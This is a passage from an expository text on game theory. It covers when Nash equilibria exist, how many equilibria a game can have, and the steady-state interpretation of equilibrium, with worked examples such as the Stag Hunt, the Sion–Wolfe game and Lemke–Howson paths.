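The potential doesn't measure how well the players do as a group. When a third car joins A, its driver saves 2 minutes and the driver left on B saves 5, but the two already on A lose 10 each, so the total rises from 104 minutes to 117.

### Strategic complements

In a game of strategic complements, each player wants to choose a higher action when the others do. In *Strategic complementarity in games*, Vives and Vravosinos (2024) give price competition between firms that sell similar but not identical products as the classic example, though not every such market qualifies.

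Suppose two firms have no costs, and a firm that charges $p$ while its rival charges $r$ sells $60 - 2p + r$ units. Each firm can charge only 8, 16, 24 or 32. A firm's best response is 16 if its rival charges 8 or 16, and 24 if its rival charges 24 or 32. The game has two pure equilibria, one in which both firms charge 16 and earn 704 each, and one in which both charge 24 and earn 864 each.

The existence theorem based on Kakutani's fixed-point theorem does not apply to this game, because four separate prices do not form a convex set. Donald Topkis instead used a theorem by Alfred Tarski, which requires only that players' responses rise when actions rise. Let $b(a)$ be the profile in which every player makes their largest best response to $a$, and write $a \le a'$ if no player's action is higher in $a$ than in $a'$. With strategic complements, $a \le a'$ implies $b(a) \le b(a')$.

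Let $C$ be the set of profiles with $a \le b(a)$, which includes the lowest profile. Let $s$ be the least upper bound of $C$, the lowest profile that is at least as high as every member. Every member satisfies $a \le b(a) \le b(s)$, so $b(s)$ is also an upper bound, and $s \le b(s)$. Applying $b$ to both sides gives $b(s) \le b(b(s))$, so $b(s)$ is in $C$ and $b(s) \le s$. Hence $b(s) = s$, and $s$ is an equilibrium. When there is only one action to plot, the response curve starts on or above the diagonal and ends on or below it. The curve can jump only upward, so it can't go from above the diagonal to below it without meeting it.

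This argument gives the largest equilibrium, and its mirror image gives the smallest. According to Vives and Vravosinos, if each player also gains when the others choose higher actions, the largest equilibrium is the best one for every player, as it is for the two firms here.

Which games the theorem covers depends on which actions count as "higher". In a Cournot duopoly each firm wants to produce less when its rival produces more, but writing one firm's output as a negative number turns the game into one of strategic complements. This works only with two firms. Vives and Vravosinos also warn that if one could order the actions after finding the equilibria, most games would qualify and the label would be meaningless. Whether ordinary prices are strategic complements is an empirical question. They cite a study of Belgian manufacturing in which large firms responded strongly to competitors'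 prices and small firms did not.

### Games with random payoffs

One way to see how common pure equilibria are in games without any such structure is to draw the payoffs at random. Suppose two players have $m$ actions each and every payoff is drawn independently from a continuous distribution, so that ties have probability zero. A cell of the table is an equilibrium if player 1's payoff is the highest of the $m$ in its column and player 2's is the highest of the $m$ in its row. These two events are independent and each has probability $1/m$, so the cell is an equilibrium with probability $1/m^2$. There are $m^2$ cells, so the expected number of pure equilibria is exactly 1 for every $m$.

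As the number of actions grows, the probability that a two-player game with random payoffs has a pure equilibrium tends to $1 - 1/e$, or about 63%. It is 87.5% when each player has two actions, about 79% with three and about 67% with ten. A large game has many cells, each with a small and nearly independent chance of being an equilibrium, so the number of equilibria approximately follows a Poisson distribution with mean 1, which gives zero with probability $1/e$. Goldberg, Goldman and Newman found the limit in 1968, and later authors proved that it also holds when the number of players grows.

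This figure depends heavily on whether payoffs can tie. *Pure Nash Equilibria and Best-Response Dynamics in Random Games* (Amiet, Collevecchio and colleagues, 2019) allows ties in games with many players and two actions each. If two payoffs tie with probability $\alpha$, a player has no reason to switch with probability $(1 + \alpha)/2$. There are $2^n$ profiles for $n$ players, so the expected number of pure equilibria is $(1 + \alpha)^n$. With 50 players and a 10% chance of ties, that is about 117.

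Letting players tolerate small losses has a similar effect. Pradelski and Tarbush (2025), in *On the existence of pure epsilon-equilibria*, studied players who accept any action whose payoff is within $\varepsilon$ of the best they could get. With independent payoffs, the probability that some pure profile is acceptable to every player tends to 1 as the number of players grows, however small $\varepsilon$ is. Positive correlation between the players' payoffs makes even exact pure equilibria almost certain. In zero-sum games with enough actions, by contrast, the probability of even an approximate pure equilibrium tends to zero if $\varepsilon$ is small. Real games are not drawn at random, and a congestion game would almost never arise by chance, so the 63% is best read as a baseline for games we know nothing about.

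### Naming the larger integer

Every game so far has an equilibrium once players can randomize. In a game that Abraham Wald published in 1945, two players each name a positive integer. The player with the larger number wins 1 from the other, and they tie if the numbers are equal.

No pure profile is an equilibrium, since a player who has not won could have named a larger number. There is no mixed equilibrium either. Suppose there were one, and take any small $\varepsilon > 0$. Player 2's probabilities sum to 1, so there is some integer $N$ such that player 2 names $N$ or more with probability below $\varepsilon$. By naming $N$, player 1 wins with probability above $1 - \varepsilon$ and gets an expected payoff above $1 - 2\varepsilon$. Player 1's equilibrium payoff must therefore be at least $1 - 2\varepsilon$ for every such $\varepsilon$, so it must be 1. By the same argument, player 2's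 must also be 1. But the payoffs sum to zero, so there is no equilibrium.

The payoffs here are bounded, and they are continuous because distinct integers are always at least 1 apart. The game has no equilibrium because the set of actions has no upper limit. An equilibrium can also fail to exist when the set of actions is bounded but doesn't include its upper endpoint. For example, a single player who may choose any number below 1, and who receives that number, has no best choice.

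### The Sion–Wolfe game

In 1957 Maurice Sion and Philip Wolfe found a game in which each player chooses a number from 0 to 1, endpoints included. The game has no equilibrium because its payoffs are discontinuous.

Each player divides one unit of force between two battlefields, and the larger force wins each field. Player 2 already has half a unit stationed on the second. If player 1 sends $x$ to the first field and player 2 sends $y$, player 1 wins the first when $y < x$ and the second when $y > x + \tfrac12$. Player 1 can never win both. The payoff to player 1, which is player 2's loss, is

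$$K(x, y) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } y < x \text{ or } y > x + \tfrac12,\\ 0 & \text{if } y = x \text{ or } y = x + \tfrac12,\\ -1 & \text{if } x < y < x + \tfrac12. \end{cases}$$

No mixed strategy guarantees player 1 more than 1/3. Let $s$ be the probability that player 1 chooses a number below one half. If $s$ is at most 1/3, player 2 can choose 1. Player 1 then wins a field only with a number below one half, and so expects at most 1/3. If $s$ is above 1/3, player 2 can choose a number below one half but close enough to it that player 1's number is still smaller with probability above 1/3. Player 1 then loses both fields with probability above 1/3 and expects less than 2/3 − 1/3 = 1/3.

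Player 2 cannot hold player 1 below 3/7 either. If player 2 chooses 1 with probability at most 4/7, player 1 can choose 1 and expect at least 3/7. If that probability is above 4/7, let $t$ be the probability that player 2 chooses a number strictly between 0 and one half. If $t$ is at most 1/7, player 1 can choose 0 and expect more than 4/7 − 1/7 = 3/7. If $t$ is above 1/7, player 1 can choose a number just below one half that beats player 2's on the first field with probability above 1/7. This number also wins the second field whenever player 2 chooses 1, so player 1 wins a field with probability above 5/7 and expects more than 5/7 − 2/7 = 3/7.

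Suppose there were an equilibrium in which player 1's expected payoff is $v$. Player 2 cannot lower $v$ by deviating, so player 1's strategy guarantees $v$, and $v$ is at most 1/3. Player 1 cannot raise $v$ by deviating, so $v$ is also at least 3/7, a contradiction. Approximate equilibria are ruled out too, because in any profile at least one player can gain 1/21, or an amount arbitrarily close to it, by deviating.

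Both halves of the proof use a number just below one half. Aspect and Ewerhart (2026) explain in *Finite Approximations of the Sion–Wolfe Game* that the outcome depends on which player can get closer to one half while staying below it, and that on a continuum neither can be closest.

### Players who do not maximize expected utility

A game with finitely many actions can also lack an equilibrium if players do not rank lotteries by expected utility, as Nash assumed they do. Nachbar notes that economists still argue about whether expected utility describes people well. Someone who maximizes expected utility and is indifferent between two lotteries is also indifferent between either one and any mixture of the two. In 1990, Vincent Crawford examined what happens without this property.

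Suppose a game has the same cycle of improving switches as Matching Pennies, but its four outcomes give player 1 four different prizes. Suppose also that player 1 finds any mixture of two equally good lotteries strictly worse than either. Then player 1 never randomizes. Player 2 has a single best response to each of player 1's actions, and player 1 would want to switch actions given that response, so the game has no equilibrium. Kakutani's theorem does not apply because, when player 1 is indifferent between the two pure actions, both are best responses but no mixture of them is.

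Crawford's remedy was to interpret player 1's probabilities as describing only what player 2 believes about player 1's choice. Under this interpretation, player 1 need not like randomizing, and an equilibrium in beliefs exists.

### Existence when payoffs jump

Economists could not avoid games with jumps in payoffs, because many models of pricing and auctions have them. In 1986 Partha Dasgupta and Eric Maskin proved that such games still have mixed equilibria if the sets of actions are closed and bounded and three conditions hold. First, jumps occur only where the players' actions stand in some exact relation, such as equal prices. Second, the sum of the payoffs never drops suddenly at such a point, which holds when customers only move from one firm to another. Third, a player at a jump can do at least as well on average by moving slightly up or down. The Sion–Wolfe game fails the third condition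 at the ends of the interval. If both players choose 1, they tie on the first field. Neither can move up, and moving down turns the tie into a loss.

*On the Existence of Pure and Mixed Strategy Nash Equilibria* (Reny, 1999) introduced a more general condition, better-reply security. A player can secure a payoff at a profile if some action yields at least that much even when the others change their actions slightly. A game is better-reply secure if, for every profile that is not an equilibrium and every list of payoffs that the players' payoffs can approach as actions approach that profile, some player can secure strictly more at the profile than the list gives them. Reny proved that a better-reply secure game has a pure equilibrium if the sets of actions are compact and convex and each player's payoff is quasi-concave in their own action.

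Price competition illustrates the condition. Two firms with no costs set prices between 0 and 1 for a single buyer, who buys from the cheaper firm and tosses a coin if the prices are equal. If the rival charges 0.6, a firm wants to charge just under 0.6, but there is no highest price below 0.6. The firm therefore has no best response, and the proof that uses Kakutani's theorem does not apply.

At least one firm still has a better reply unless both charge 0. Suppose both charge 0.6. Each expects 0.3, but at nearby prices the payoffs can approach 0.6 for one firm and 0 for the other. In every case, at least one firm gets no more than 0.3. That firm can secure 0.5 by charging 0.5, which undercuts any price near 0.6. The same reasoning applies to any equal positive prices. If the prices differ and both are positive, the firm with the higher price can secure a profit by charging half the lower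 price. If only one firm charges 0, it can secure a profit by charging half the other's price. The remaining profile, in which both firms charge 0, is an equilibrium.

First-price auctions need the full strength of better-reply security. *Nash Equilibrium in Discontinuous Games* (Reny, 2020) gives an example with two bidders whose private values are uniformly distributed between 1 and 3. Each bids slightly under 1 if their value is at most 2, and exactly 1 otherwise. As the lower bid rises toward 1, each bidder's expected payoff approaches 5/8. When the lower bid reaches 1, the bidders always tie and each expected payoff drops to 1/2. Dasgupta and Maskin's theorem does not allow this fall in the sum of payoffs. But a bidder who always bids 9/8 can secure at least 3/4, so better-reply security still holds.

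For mixed equilibria, one can treat each mixed strategy as an action and apply the same theorem, but checking its conditions in the original game is not enough. Carmona (2003), in *On the Existence of Equilibria in Discontinuous Games*, pointed out that players in the Sion–Wolfe game can secure nearly their current payoff at every pure profile, but not at every mixed one.

### What it means for a game to have no equilibrium

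Osborne and Rubinstein regard an existence theorem mainly as a check that a model is consistent with a steady state. If a game has no equilibrium, then whatever the players do, at least one of them has a reason to act differently. Sometimes, though, no equilibrium exists because of a detail that the modeller added for convenience.

*All Games Have Equilibria* (Khan, Pedersen and Stinchcombe, 2026) gives an example in which customers live evenly along a street from 0 to 1 and go to the nearer of two shops. Shop 1 can locate anywhere from 0 to 0.8, and shop 2 anywhere from 0.8 to 1. Shop 2 always does best at 0.8. Shop 1's share of the customers approaches 80% as it moves towards 0.8 from the left, but at 0.8 itself the shops split the customers equally. Shop 1 therefore has no best location, and the game has no equilibrium. In practice shop 1 would settle next to shop 2, and the model has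 no equilibrium only because no position to the left of 0.8 is the closest to it. Leo Simon and William Zame proposed in 1990 that the solution should determine how ties are split. If a tie at 0.8 gave shop 1 80% of the customers, it would be an equilibrium for both shops to locate there.

The Sion–Wolfe game is almost as fragile. Aspect and Ewerhart show that an equilibrium exists if player 2's head start is slightly more or less than half a unit. Replacing the continuum with a fine grid also restores existence, but player 1's expected payoff is then 2/5 if the grid divides the interval into an even number of steps and 3/7 if the number is odd.

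Khan and colleagues blame the usual definition of probability. They require probabilities to add up only over finitely many separate events, not infinitely many. A strategy can then place all its weight "just below 0.8" without placing any on a particular number. With such strategies, every game with bounded payoffs has an equilibrium, but expected payoffs may be indeterminate. In the integer game, for example, both players can choose "larger than any given number", and player 1's expected payoff can then be anything from −1 to 1. Aspect and Ewerhart object that this changes the game rather than solving it. Khan and colleagues reply, in effect, that a continuum is an incomplete description until one says which large finite sets it stands for. On either view, the original model omits the fact that decides the outcome, which is who can get closer to the critical point.

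The integer game is different because no small change to the game solves the problem. With a cap of one million, both players name one million, and a higher cap only raises the number they name. If each of two rivals gains by outdoing the other and nothing in the situation limits them, a model with no steady state describes them correctly, because they will keep escalating until something outside the model stops them.

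## How many equilibria a game can have

The Stag Hunt has three equilibria. Two are pure, (Stag, Stag) and (Hare, Hare), and the third is mixed. If one hunter chooses Stag with probability $q$, the other expects $4q$ from Stag and 3 from Hare, which are equal when $q = 3/4$. So if both hunters choose Stag with probability 3/4, neither can gain by deviating. Each expects a payoff of 3, the same as in (Hare, Hare). They catch the stag with probability 9/16, and with probability 3/8 one of them waits for it alone.

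### Two-by-two games

Suppose first that each player has a single best response to each of the other's two actions. If one player's best response is the same to both, as in the Prisoner's Dilemma, that player uses it in every equilibrium. The other player has one best response to it, so the game has one equilibrium, which is pure.

Otherwise, each player's best response changes when the other's action does. In the Stag Hunt and in Bach or Stravinsky, both players want to match. In Hawk–Dove, both want to differ, but if we swap the names of one player's actions, both want to match. Each of these three games has two pure equilibria and one mixed equilibrium. In Matching Pennies, one player wants to match and the other wants to differ, so the only equilibrium is mixed.

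When payoffs tie, a game can have other numbers of equilibria. Suppose each hunter's share of the stag is worth $s$ instead of 4. In the mixed equilibrium, each hunter then chooses Stag with probability $3/s$. As $s$ falls towards 3, this probability rises to 1, so the mixed equilibrium approaches (Stag, Stag). At $s = 3$ they coincide, and the game has two equilibria. When $s$ is below 3, Hare is better whatever the other hunter does, so (Hare, Hare) is the only equilibrium.

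A game with ties can also have infinitely many equilibria. In the next table, player 1 is a firm that can enter a market, and player 2 is a firm already in it that can respond with a price war.

| | Fight | Yield |
|---|---|---|
| **Enter** | 0, 0 | 2, 1 |
| **Stay out** | 1, 2 | 1, 2 |

(Enter, Yield) is an equilibrium. There are also infinitely many equilibria in which player 1 stays out. Player 2's choice then makes no difference, so player 2 may choose Fight with any probability, and staying out is a best response whenever that probability is at least one half. Nash gave an extreme case in which each player's payoff depends only on the other's action, so every profile is an equilibrium.

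### Why the number is almost always odd

Robert Wilson and Joachim Rosenmüller independently proved in 1971 that almost every finite game has a finite and odd number of equilibria. Harsanyi (1973), in *Oddness of the number of equilibrium points*, gave another proof and made "almost every" precise. A two-by-two game has eight payoffs, so we can treat it as a point in eight-dimensional space. The exceptional games form a closed set with zero volume. Payoffs drawn from a continuous distribution therefore produce an exceptional game with probability zero. If a game is not exceptional, a small enough change in its payoffs won't make it exceptional.

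Harsanyi changed the game by adding a term that rewards players for spreading their probabilities evenly. For a number $t$ between 0 and 1, player $i$'s payoff becomes

$$(1 - t)\,U_i(\alpha) + t \sum_{a_i} \log \alpha_i(a_i).$$

At $t = 1$ players care only about the second term, so each gives equal probability to every action and there is one equilibrium. At $t = 0$ we have the original game. In almost every game, the equilibria for all values of $t$ form curves, and no curve can stop at a value of $t$ strictly between 0 and 1. One curve starts at the single equilibrium at $t = 1$, so it must end at an equilibrium of the original game. Each remaining equilibrium of the original game lies on a curve that starts and ends at $t = 0$, so these equilibria come in pairs and the total number is odd.

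In the Stag Hunt, both hunters choose Stag with the same probability $p$ in every equilibrium of the altered game, where $p$ satisfies

$$(1 - t)\,p(1 - p)(4p - 3) + t(1 - 2p) = 0.$$

The curve that starts at $t = 1$ and $p = 1/2$ leads to (Hare, Hare). At $t = 0.05$ there are three solutions, with $p$ at about 0.02, 0.80 and 0.93. The upper two meet and disappear when $t$ reaches about 0.07, so they lie on a single curve, which joins the mixed equilibrium to (Stag, Stag). These are the same two equilibria that merge when the value of the stag falls.

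Harsanyi's theorem assumes that every payoff can vary separately, which is not true of many models. In the entry game, the two cells in the bottom row describe the same outcome, so their payoffs stay equal when the values of the outcomes change slightly, and the infinite set of equilibria remains. Potential games also form a set of zero volume among all games, so the theorem would allow every one of them to be an exception. *Regular Potential Games* (2017) proves that almost all potential games, and almost all games in which the players have identical payoffs, have a finite and odd number of equilibria.

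### The Lemke–Howson paths

In 1964, Carlton Lemke and J. T. Howson found a more concrete way to pair up equilibria in two-player games. It applies to nondegenerate games, in which no mixed strategy has more pure best responses than the number of actions it uses.

In equilibrium, every action is either unused or a best response. In the Stag Hunt, we can track this by labelling player 1's Stag and Hare S1 and H1, and player 2's S2 and H2. A player's strategy has the labels of that player's unused actions and of the other player's best responses to it. Two strategies form an equilibrium if together they have all four labels. The method also needs an artificial starting point for each player, at which the player uses no action and the other player has no best response.

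| Position | Player 1's labels | Player 2's labels |
|---|---|---|
| Start | S1, H1 | S2, H2 |
| Stag | H1, S2 | H2, S1 |
| Stag with probability 3/4 | S2, H2 | S1, H1 |
| Hare | H2, S1 | H1, S2 |

Each player's positions are the corners of a four-sided figure, listed in order, with Hare next to Start. Moving along a side replaces one label with another.

The two starting points together have all four labels. If S1 is allowed to be missing, player 1 can drop it by moving from Start to Stag, which picks up S2. Player 2 already has S2, so player 2 drops the duplicate by moving from Start to Stag, which picks up S1. All four labels are present again, and the path ends at (Stag, Stag). If the path starts at the mixed equilibrium instead, player 2 drops S1 by moving to Hare, which picks up S2. Player 1 then drops the duplicate S2 by moving to Hare, which picks up S1, so this path ends at (Hare,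 Hare).

In larger games the figures are polytopes, the many-dimensional versions of polygons, but the argument is the same. Partway along a path, one label is missing and one is duplicated. Either player can drop the duplicate, so there are two possible moves, and one of them goes back the way the path came. The path therefore never branches. At a pair of corners with all the labels, the only move is to drop the chosen label. There are finitely many corners, so a path that starts at such a pair must end at another one. The number of fully labelled pairs is therefore even, and removing the artificial pair leaves an odd number of equilibria.

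Unlike Nash's proofs, this proof gives a procedure for finding an equilibrium, although in some games the path is extremely long. Which equilibria the paths join depends on the dropped label. Dropping H1 instead of S1 joins the starting point to (Hare, Hare) and the mixed equilibrium to (Stag, Stag). No choice of label leads from the starting point to the mixed equilibrium.

Lloyd Shapley explained this in 1974 by giving each equilibrium a sign, its index. Add a constant to each player's payoffs so that they are all positive. In a nondegenerate game, both players use the same number $k$ of actions in any given equilibrium. Let $A'$ and $B'$ be the tables of their payoffs restricted to those actions. Then

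$$\text{index} = (-1)^{k+1}\,\text{sign}(\det A' \cdot \det B').$$

In a pure equilibrium, both determinants are single positive numbers and the index is +1. For the mixed equilibrium of the Stag Hunt, adding 1 to every payoff gives two determinants of 16, so the index is −1. The artificial equilibrium also has index −1. *Finding a Positive Index Nash Equilibrium is PPADS-Complete* (2026) directs each path from an equilibrium of index −1 to one of index +1. Equilibria with index +1 therefore outnumber the genuine ones with index −1 by exactly one, so a nondegenerate game with $m$ pure equilibria has at least $m - 1$ mixed ones.

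### The largest possible number

Suppose two players have the same $n$ actions, and both receive 1 if they choose the same action and 0 otherwise. If both randomize equally over the same nonempty set of $k$ actions, each action in the set gives an expected payoff of $1/k$ and any other gives 0, so this is an equilibrium. The game has no other equilibria, so it has exactly $2^n - 1$, one for each nonempty set of actions.

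Thomas Quint and Martin Shubik conjectured in 1997 that no nondegenerate $n$-by-$n$ game has more than $2^n - 1$ equilibria. They also proved that for every odd number from 1 to $2^n - 1$, some $n$-by-$n$ game has exactly that many equilibria. *The Nash Equilibrium Revisited* (2007) quotes this result.

In a nondegenerate game, different equilibria use different corners of a player's polytope, and one corner belongs to the artificial equilibrium. The number of equilibria is therefore at most one less than the number of corners. In 1970, Peter McMullen proved how many corners a polytope of a given dimension and number of faces can have at most.

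| Actions per player | $2^n - 1$ | Limit from counting corners | Largest number of equilibria |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 3 | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| 4 | 15 | 19 | 15 |
| 5 | 31 | 41 | 31 |
| 6 | 63 | 111 | at least 75 |

Counting corners is enough to prove the conjecture for up to three actions. Hans Keiding proved it for four actions in 1997, as did Andrew McLennan and In-Uck Park in 1999. But von Stengel (1999), in *New maximal numbers of equilibria in bimatrix games*, refuted the general conjecture with a six-by-six game that has 75 equilibria. He built it from polytopes with the maximum number of corners, choosing the labels so that many corners of one polytope matched corners of the other. For large $n$, the same method gives about $2.4^n/\sqrt{n}$ equilibria.

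*A Stable-Set Bound and Maximal Numbers of Nash Equilibria in Bimatrix Games* (Ickstadt, Theobald and von Stengel, 2024) proves the conjecture for the remaining case, five actions. The proof uses the index. If two corners of a polytope both belong to equilibria and are joined by an edge, their equilibria have opposite signs. At most two corners of a triangular face can therefore belong to equilibria, because every pair of its corners is joined by an edge and there are only two signs. More generally, the equilibrium corners split into two groups of equal size, with no edge between members of the same group.

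A computer can quickly find the largest such groups in a given polytope. Ickstadt and colleagues checked all 159,375 types of five-dimensional polytope with ten faces in which every two faces meet. None allowed more than 32 equilibria, including the artificial one. There is no complete list of the polytopes in which some two faces do not meet, so the researchers handled these with a separate argument about such a pair of faces.

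The maximum number of equilibria follows no simple pattern when one player has more actions than the other. Ickstadt, Theobald and von Stengel (2026), in *Equilibrium Numbers in Non-Square Bimatrix Games*, report that a two-by-$n$ game has at most $n + 1$ equilibria if $n$ is even and at most $n$ if $n$ is odd. For three-by-$n$ games the maximum is $2n + 1$ when $n$ is 3 or at least 5, but a three-by-four game has at most seven. They also prove by computer search that a four-by-five game has at most 17, below the limit of 26 obtained by counting corners.

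Games can have more equilibria when a third player is added. Turocy's *Computing equilibria in games with three or more players* (2016) gives a game in which three players with two actions each have nine equilibria, the most that a game of this size can have if none of its equilibria are arbitrarily close to others. For two players with identical payoffs, Quint and Shubik proved in 2002 that their limit on the number of equilibria always holds, according to *Rank-1 Games With Exponentially Many Nash Equilibria* (2012).

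The payoffs in the record-breaking games vary greatly in size and must be very precise, or some of the equilibria disappear. Ickstadt and colleagues call these games "numerically brittle" and think they are unlikely to arise in practice. Large numbers of equilibria are still common, however. McLennan and Johannes Berg showed in 2005 that the expected number in a two-player game with random payoffs grows exponentially with the number of actions. The expected number of pure equilibria stays at 1, so almost all of the equilibria are mixed.

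### Conditions for a single equilibrium

The Cournot duopoly with costs of 30 per unit cannot have more than one equilibrium. Each firm responds to a change in its rival's output by changing its own by half as much in the opposite direction. If there were two equilibria, the difference between firm 1's outputs in them would be half the size of the difference between firm 2's, and vice versa, which is possible only if both differences are zero.

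J. Ben Rosen found a more general condition in 1965. Suppose the sets of actions are compact and convex, and each player's payoff is concave and smooth in their own action. Write $\nabla_i u_i(a)$ for the rate at which player $i$'s payoff changes as $i$'s own action increases, starting from profile $a$. There is exactly one equilibrium if some positive weights $r_i$ satisfy

$$\sum_i r_i\,(b_i - a_i) \cdot \bigl(\nabla_i u_i(a) - \nabla_i u_i(b)\bigr) > 0$$

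for every two different profiles $a$ and $b$. To see why, suppose $a$ and $b$ were both equilibria. At $a$, player $i$ cannot gain by moving towards $b_i$, so $(b_i - a_i) \cdot \nabla_i u_i(a) \le 0$. At $b$, player $i$ cannot gain by moving towards $a_i$, so $(a_i - b_i) \cdot \nabla_i u_i(b) \le 0$. Adding these inequalities for all players, with the weights, makes the sum at most zero, which contradicts the condition.

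Roughly, the condition requires a player's own action to affect the player's marginal payoff more than the others' actions do. In the duopoly, if the two profiles differ by $d_1$ and $d_2$, the sum with equal weights is $d_1^2 + d_2^2 + (d_1 + d_2)^2$, which is positive. But the condition never holds for mixed strategies in a finite game, because a player's expected payoff is linear in the player's own probabilities, so the sum is zero if only that player's strategy changes.

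Other methods can prove uniqueness in particular families of games. In a game with strategic complements, there is only one pure equilibrium if the largest and smallest pure equilibria coincide. In a nondegenerate two-player game, the equilibrium is unique if every equilibrium must have index +1, because a second equilibrium with index +1 would require one with index −1.

A game can have several equilibria that differ only in which player takes which action. The game in which the four drivers choose between two roads has four pure equilibria, one for each driver who might be alone on road B. In all four, three cars take road A and one takes road B.

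### When several equilibria do no harm

In a two-player zero-sum game, it doesn't matter if the players have different equilibria in mind. Let $u$ be player 1's payoff, which player 2 wants to minimize, and let $(x, y)$ and $(x', y')$ be two equilibria. Player 1 cannot gain by leaving the first, and player 2 cannot gain by leaving the second, so

$$u(x, y) \ge u(x', y) \ge u(x', y').$$

Exchanging the roles of the two equilibria gives $u(x', y') \ge u(x, y') \ge u(x, y)$, so all four payoffs equal a common value $v$. Player 1 cannot get more than $v$ against $y'$, and player 2 cannot hold player 1 below $v$ against $x$, so $(x, y')$ is also an equilibrium.

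Nash called a game "solvable" if its equilibria can be interchanged in this way. He proved that in a solvable game each player's equilibrium strategies form a convex set. Any mixture of two of a player's equilibrium strategies is therefore also an equilibrium strategy, so a solvable game has either one equilibrium or infinitely many.

Bach or Stravinsky is not solvable, because two players can each choose an equilibrium action and still not be in equilibrium together. If player 1 acts on (Bach, Bach) and player 2 on (Stravinsky, Stravinsky), they end up at different concerts and both get 0. When two concertgoers from towns with different habits meet, at least one of them must adjust, unlike two people who learned to play a zero-sum game in different places. Nash gave a similar game with heavier losses from a mismatch and remarked that "empirical tests show a tendency toward" one of its equilibria.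 His theory did not explain which of several equilibria people would come to play.

The equilibria of a zero-sum game with three players need not be interchangeable. We can add to Bach or Stravinsky a third player who has no choices and whose payoff is minus the sum of the other two players' payoffs. The game is now zero-sum, but the first two players' incentives are unchanged, so it is still not an equilibrium for one to choose Bach and the other Stravinsky, even though both choosing Bach and both choosing Stravinsky are equilibria.

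### Deciding whether there is a second equilibrium

Itzhak Gilboa and Eitan Zemel proved in 1989 that deciding whether a finite two-player game has more than one equilibrium is NP-hard. Unless P = NP, no algorithm can decide this for every such game in a number of steps that grows only polynomially with the size of the game.

Vincent Conitzer and Tuomas Sandholm later gave a proof that makes clear why the problem is hard. They start from a standard NP-complete problem, deciding whether any assignment of true and false to the variables of a logical formula satisfies it. They turn the formula into a two-player game in which both players choosing a certain default action is always an equilibrium. If some assignment satisfies the formula, the game has another equilibrium, in which both players choose with equal probability among the statements that make up the assignment, such as "$x$ is true"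 and "$y$ is false". The game also includes actions that let a player profit if the other's mixture leaves out a variable or fails to satisfy part of the formula, so if no assignment works, the default equilibrium is the only one. A fast way to detect a second equilibrium would therefore also be a fast way to tell whether the formula can be satisfied.

This result concerns the worst case, and small games are manageable. Ickstadt and colleagues describe an algorithm that goes through the corners of one player's polytope and looks for matching corners of the other's, which is faster than trying every combination of actions. With ten actions per player, McMullen's theorem limits the number of corners to 4,004, but the limit grows by a factor of about 2.6 each time both players gain an action.

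## Equilibrium as a steady state among experienced players

Nash equilibrium requires each player to have correct beliefs about what the others will do. In the steady-state interpretation, players get these beliefs from experience. The main alternative is that they deduce what the others will do from one another's rationality.

### Experience as the source of correct beliefs

Osborne describes an idealized setting in which experience could supply such beliefs. Each role in the game has its own large population of potential players, and each play brings together one person drawn at random from every population. People play often and against changing opponents, so they learn how a typical opponent behaves without getting to know any particular one. In each play they choose what is best on that occasion, without trying to influence what anyone does later.

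Trade between buyers and sellers comes fairly close to this. Many buyers deal with a given seller only once, and a large shop seldom knows who its customers are. Someone who has bought several used cars has a good idea of how far a seller will lower the price, even if that seller is a stranger.

In a Nash equilibrium, each player chooses the best action given their beliefs about the others, and these beliefs are correct. A player can satisfy the first condition alone, but the second involves all the players together. Suppose one hunter in the Stag Hunt expects Stag and chooses Stag, while the other expects Hare and chooses Hare. Both respond optimally to their beliefs, but both beliefs are wrong, so the outcome is not an equilibrium. With three players, correct beliefs also require players 1 and 2 to expect the same action from player 3.

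Experience is meant to remove such errors. If hunters in a valley have always gone for hares, a newcomer who waits for the stag will go hungry a few times and learn what the others do. Once people play the same equilibrium every time, past behaviour accurately predicts future behaviour, and nobody who relies on it has a reason to change. Osborne therefore describes an equilibrium as a stable "social norm". In any other pattern, at least one person who knows the pattern has a reason to act differently. This argument shows which patterns can last, but it does not show that a population will settle into one.

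### The mass-action argument in Nash's thesis

Nash made a similar argument, which also covers mixed equilibria, in the last pages of his 1950 thesis. He called it the "mass-action" interpretation. According to Kuhn and colleagues, it appears in none of his other publications, and few people knew of it until the 1990s.

We assume that each role has its own population, that people are matched at random to play, and that a stable share of each population uses each action. People in different roles do not collaborate, so the probability of any action profile is the product of the shares that use its actions, as it would be if each role's player used a mixed strategy with those shares as probabilities. A person who uses a given action therefore earns, on average, that action's expected payoff against the other roles' mixed strategies.

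Nash then assumed that participants "accumulate empirical information" about how well each pure strategy does. With enough experience, they know each strategy's average payoff and use only the strategies with the highest. Every strategy in use is then a best response. Nash had shown that this condition is equivalent to equilibrium, so the population shares form an equilibrium.

Suppose that 70% of the people in player 1's role in Matching Pennies show Head. People in player 2's role win when the sides differ, so they lose 40 cents a game on average with Head and win 40 cents with Tail. Once they know this, they all show Tail. Everyone in player 1's role then does better with Tail as well, so the 70% cannot last. Both populations must be evenly split for experience to favour neither side of the coin.

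The argument depends on random matching. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, let $x$ be the share of people who stay quiet, and suppose 60% of the time people meet someone who acts as they do, and otherwise they meet a random person. Those who stay quiet then earn $2(0.6 + 0.4x) = 1.2 + 0.8x$ on average, and those who fink earn $1 + 0.8x$. In players' experience, Quiet therefore does better, although Fink is the only equilibrium action.

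Nash acknowledged that "we can only expect some sort of approximate equilibrium", because people's information, their use of it and the stability of the shares would all be imperfect. Blume (1995) adds in *Population Games* that later research found the relationship between population behaviour and equilibrium to be more complex than Nash's remarks suggest.

### What the participants need to know

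The steady-state interpretation requires much less than complete information. In Bach or Stravinsky, people in player 1's role need to know how often their partners go to each concert and how much they themselves enjoy each outcome. They don't need to know which composer their partners prefer. If the partners' tastes changed, people in player 1's role would have no reason to respond until the partners' behaviour changed too.

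Participants do not need to think of the situation as a game. Mailath (1998), in *Do People Play Nash Equilibrium?*, points out that people who copy successful behaviour need to know what succeeded, but do not need to know why. They can copy it without distinguishing the rules of the game from their opponents' habits.

### Actions that nobody uses

Nash's argument assumes that participants know how well every action does, but nobody has experience of an action that is not in use, and people can copy only what somebody is already doing. At the 1994 Nobel seminar on Nash's work, which Kuhn and colleagues published, the economist Jörgen Weibull examined when this matters.

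In Weibull's model, individuals in very large populations reconsider their actions at random moments. The population state, which is the share of each population using each action, then changes smoothly over time. A state is stationary if these shares stay constant.

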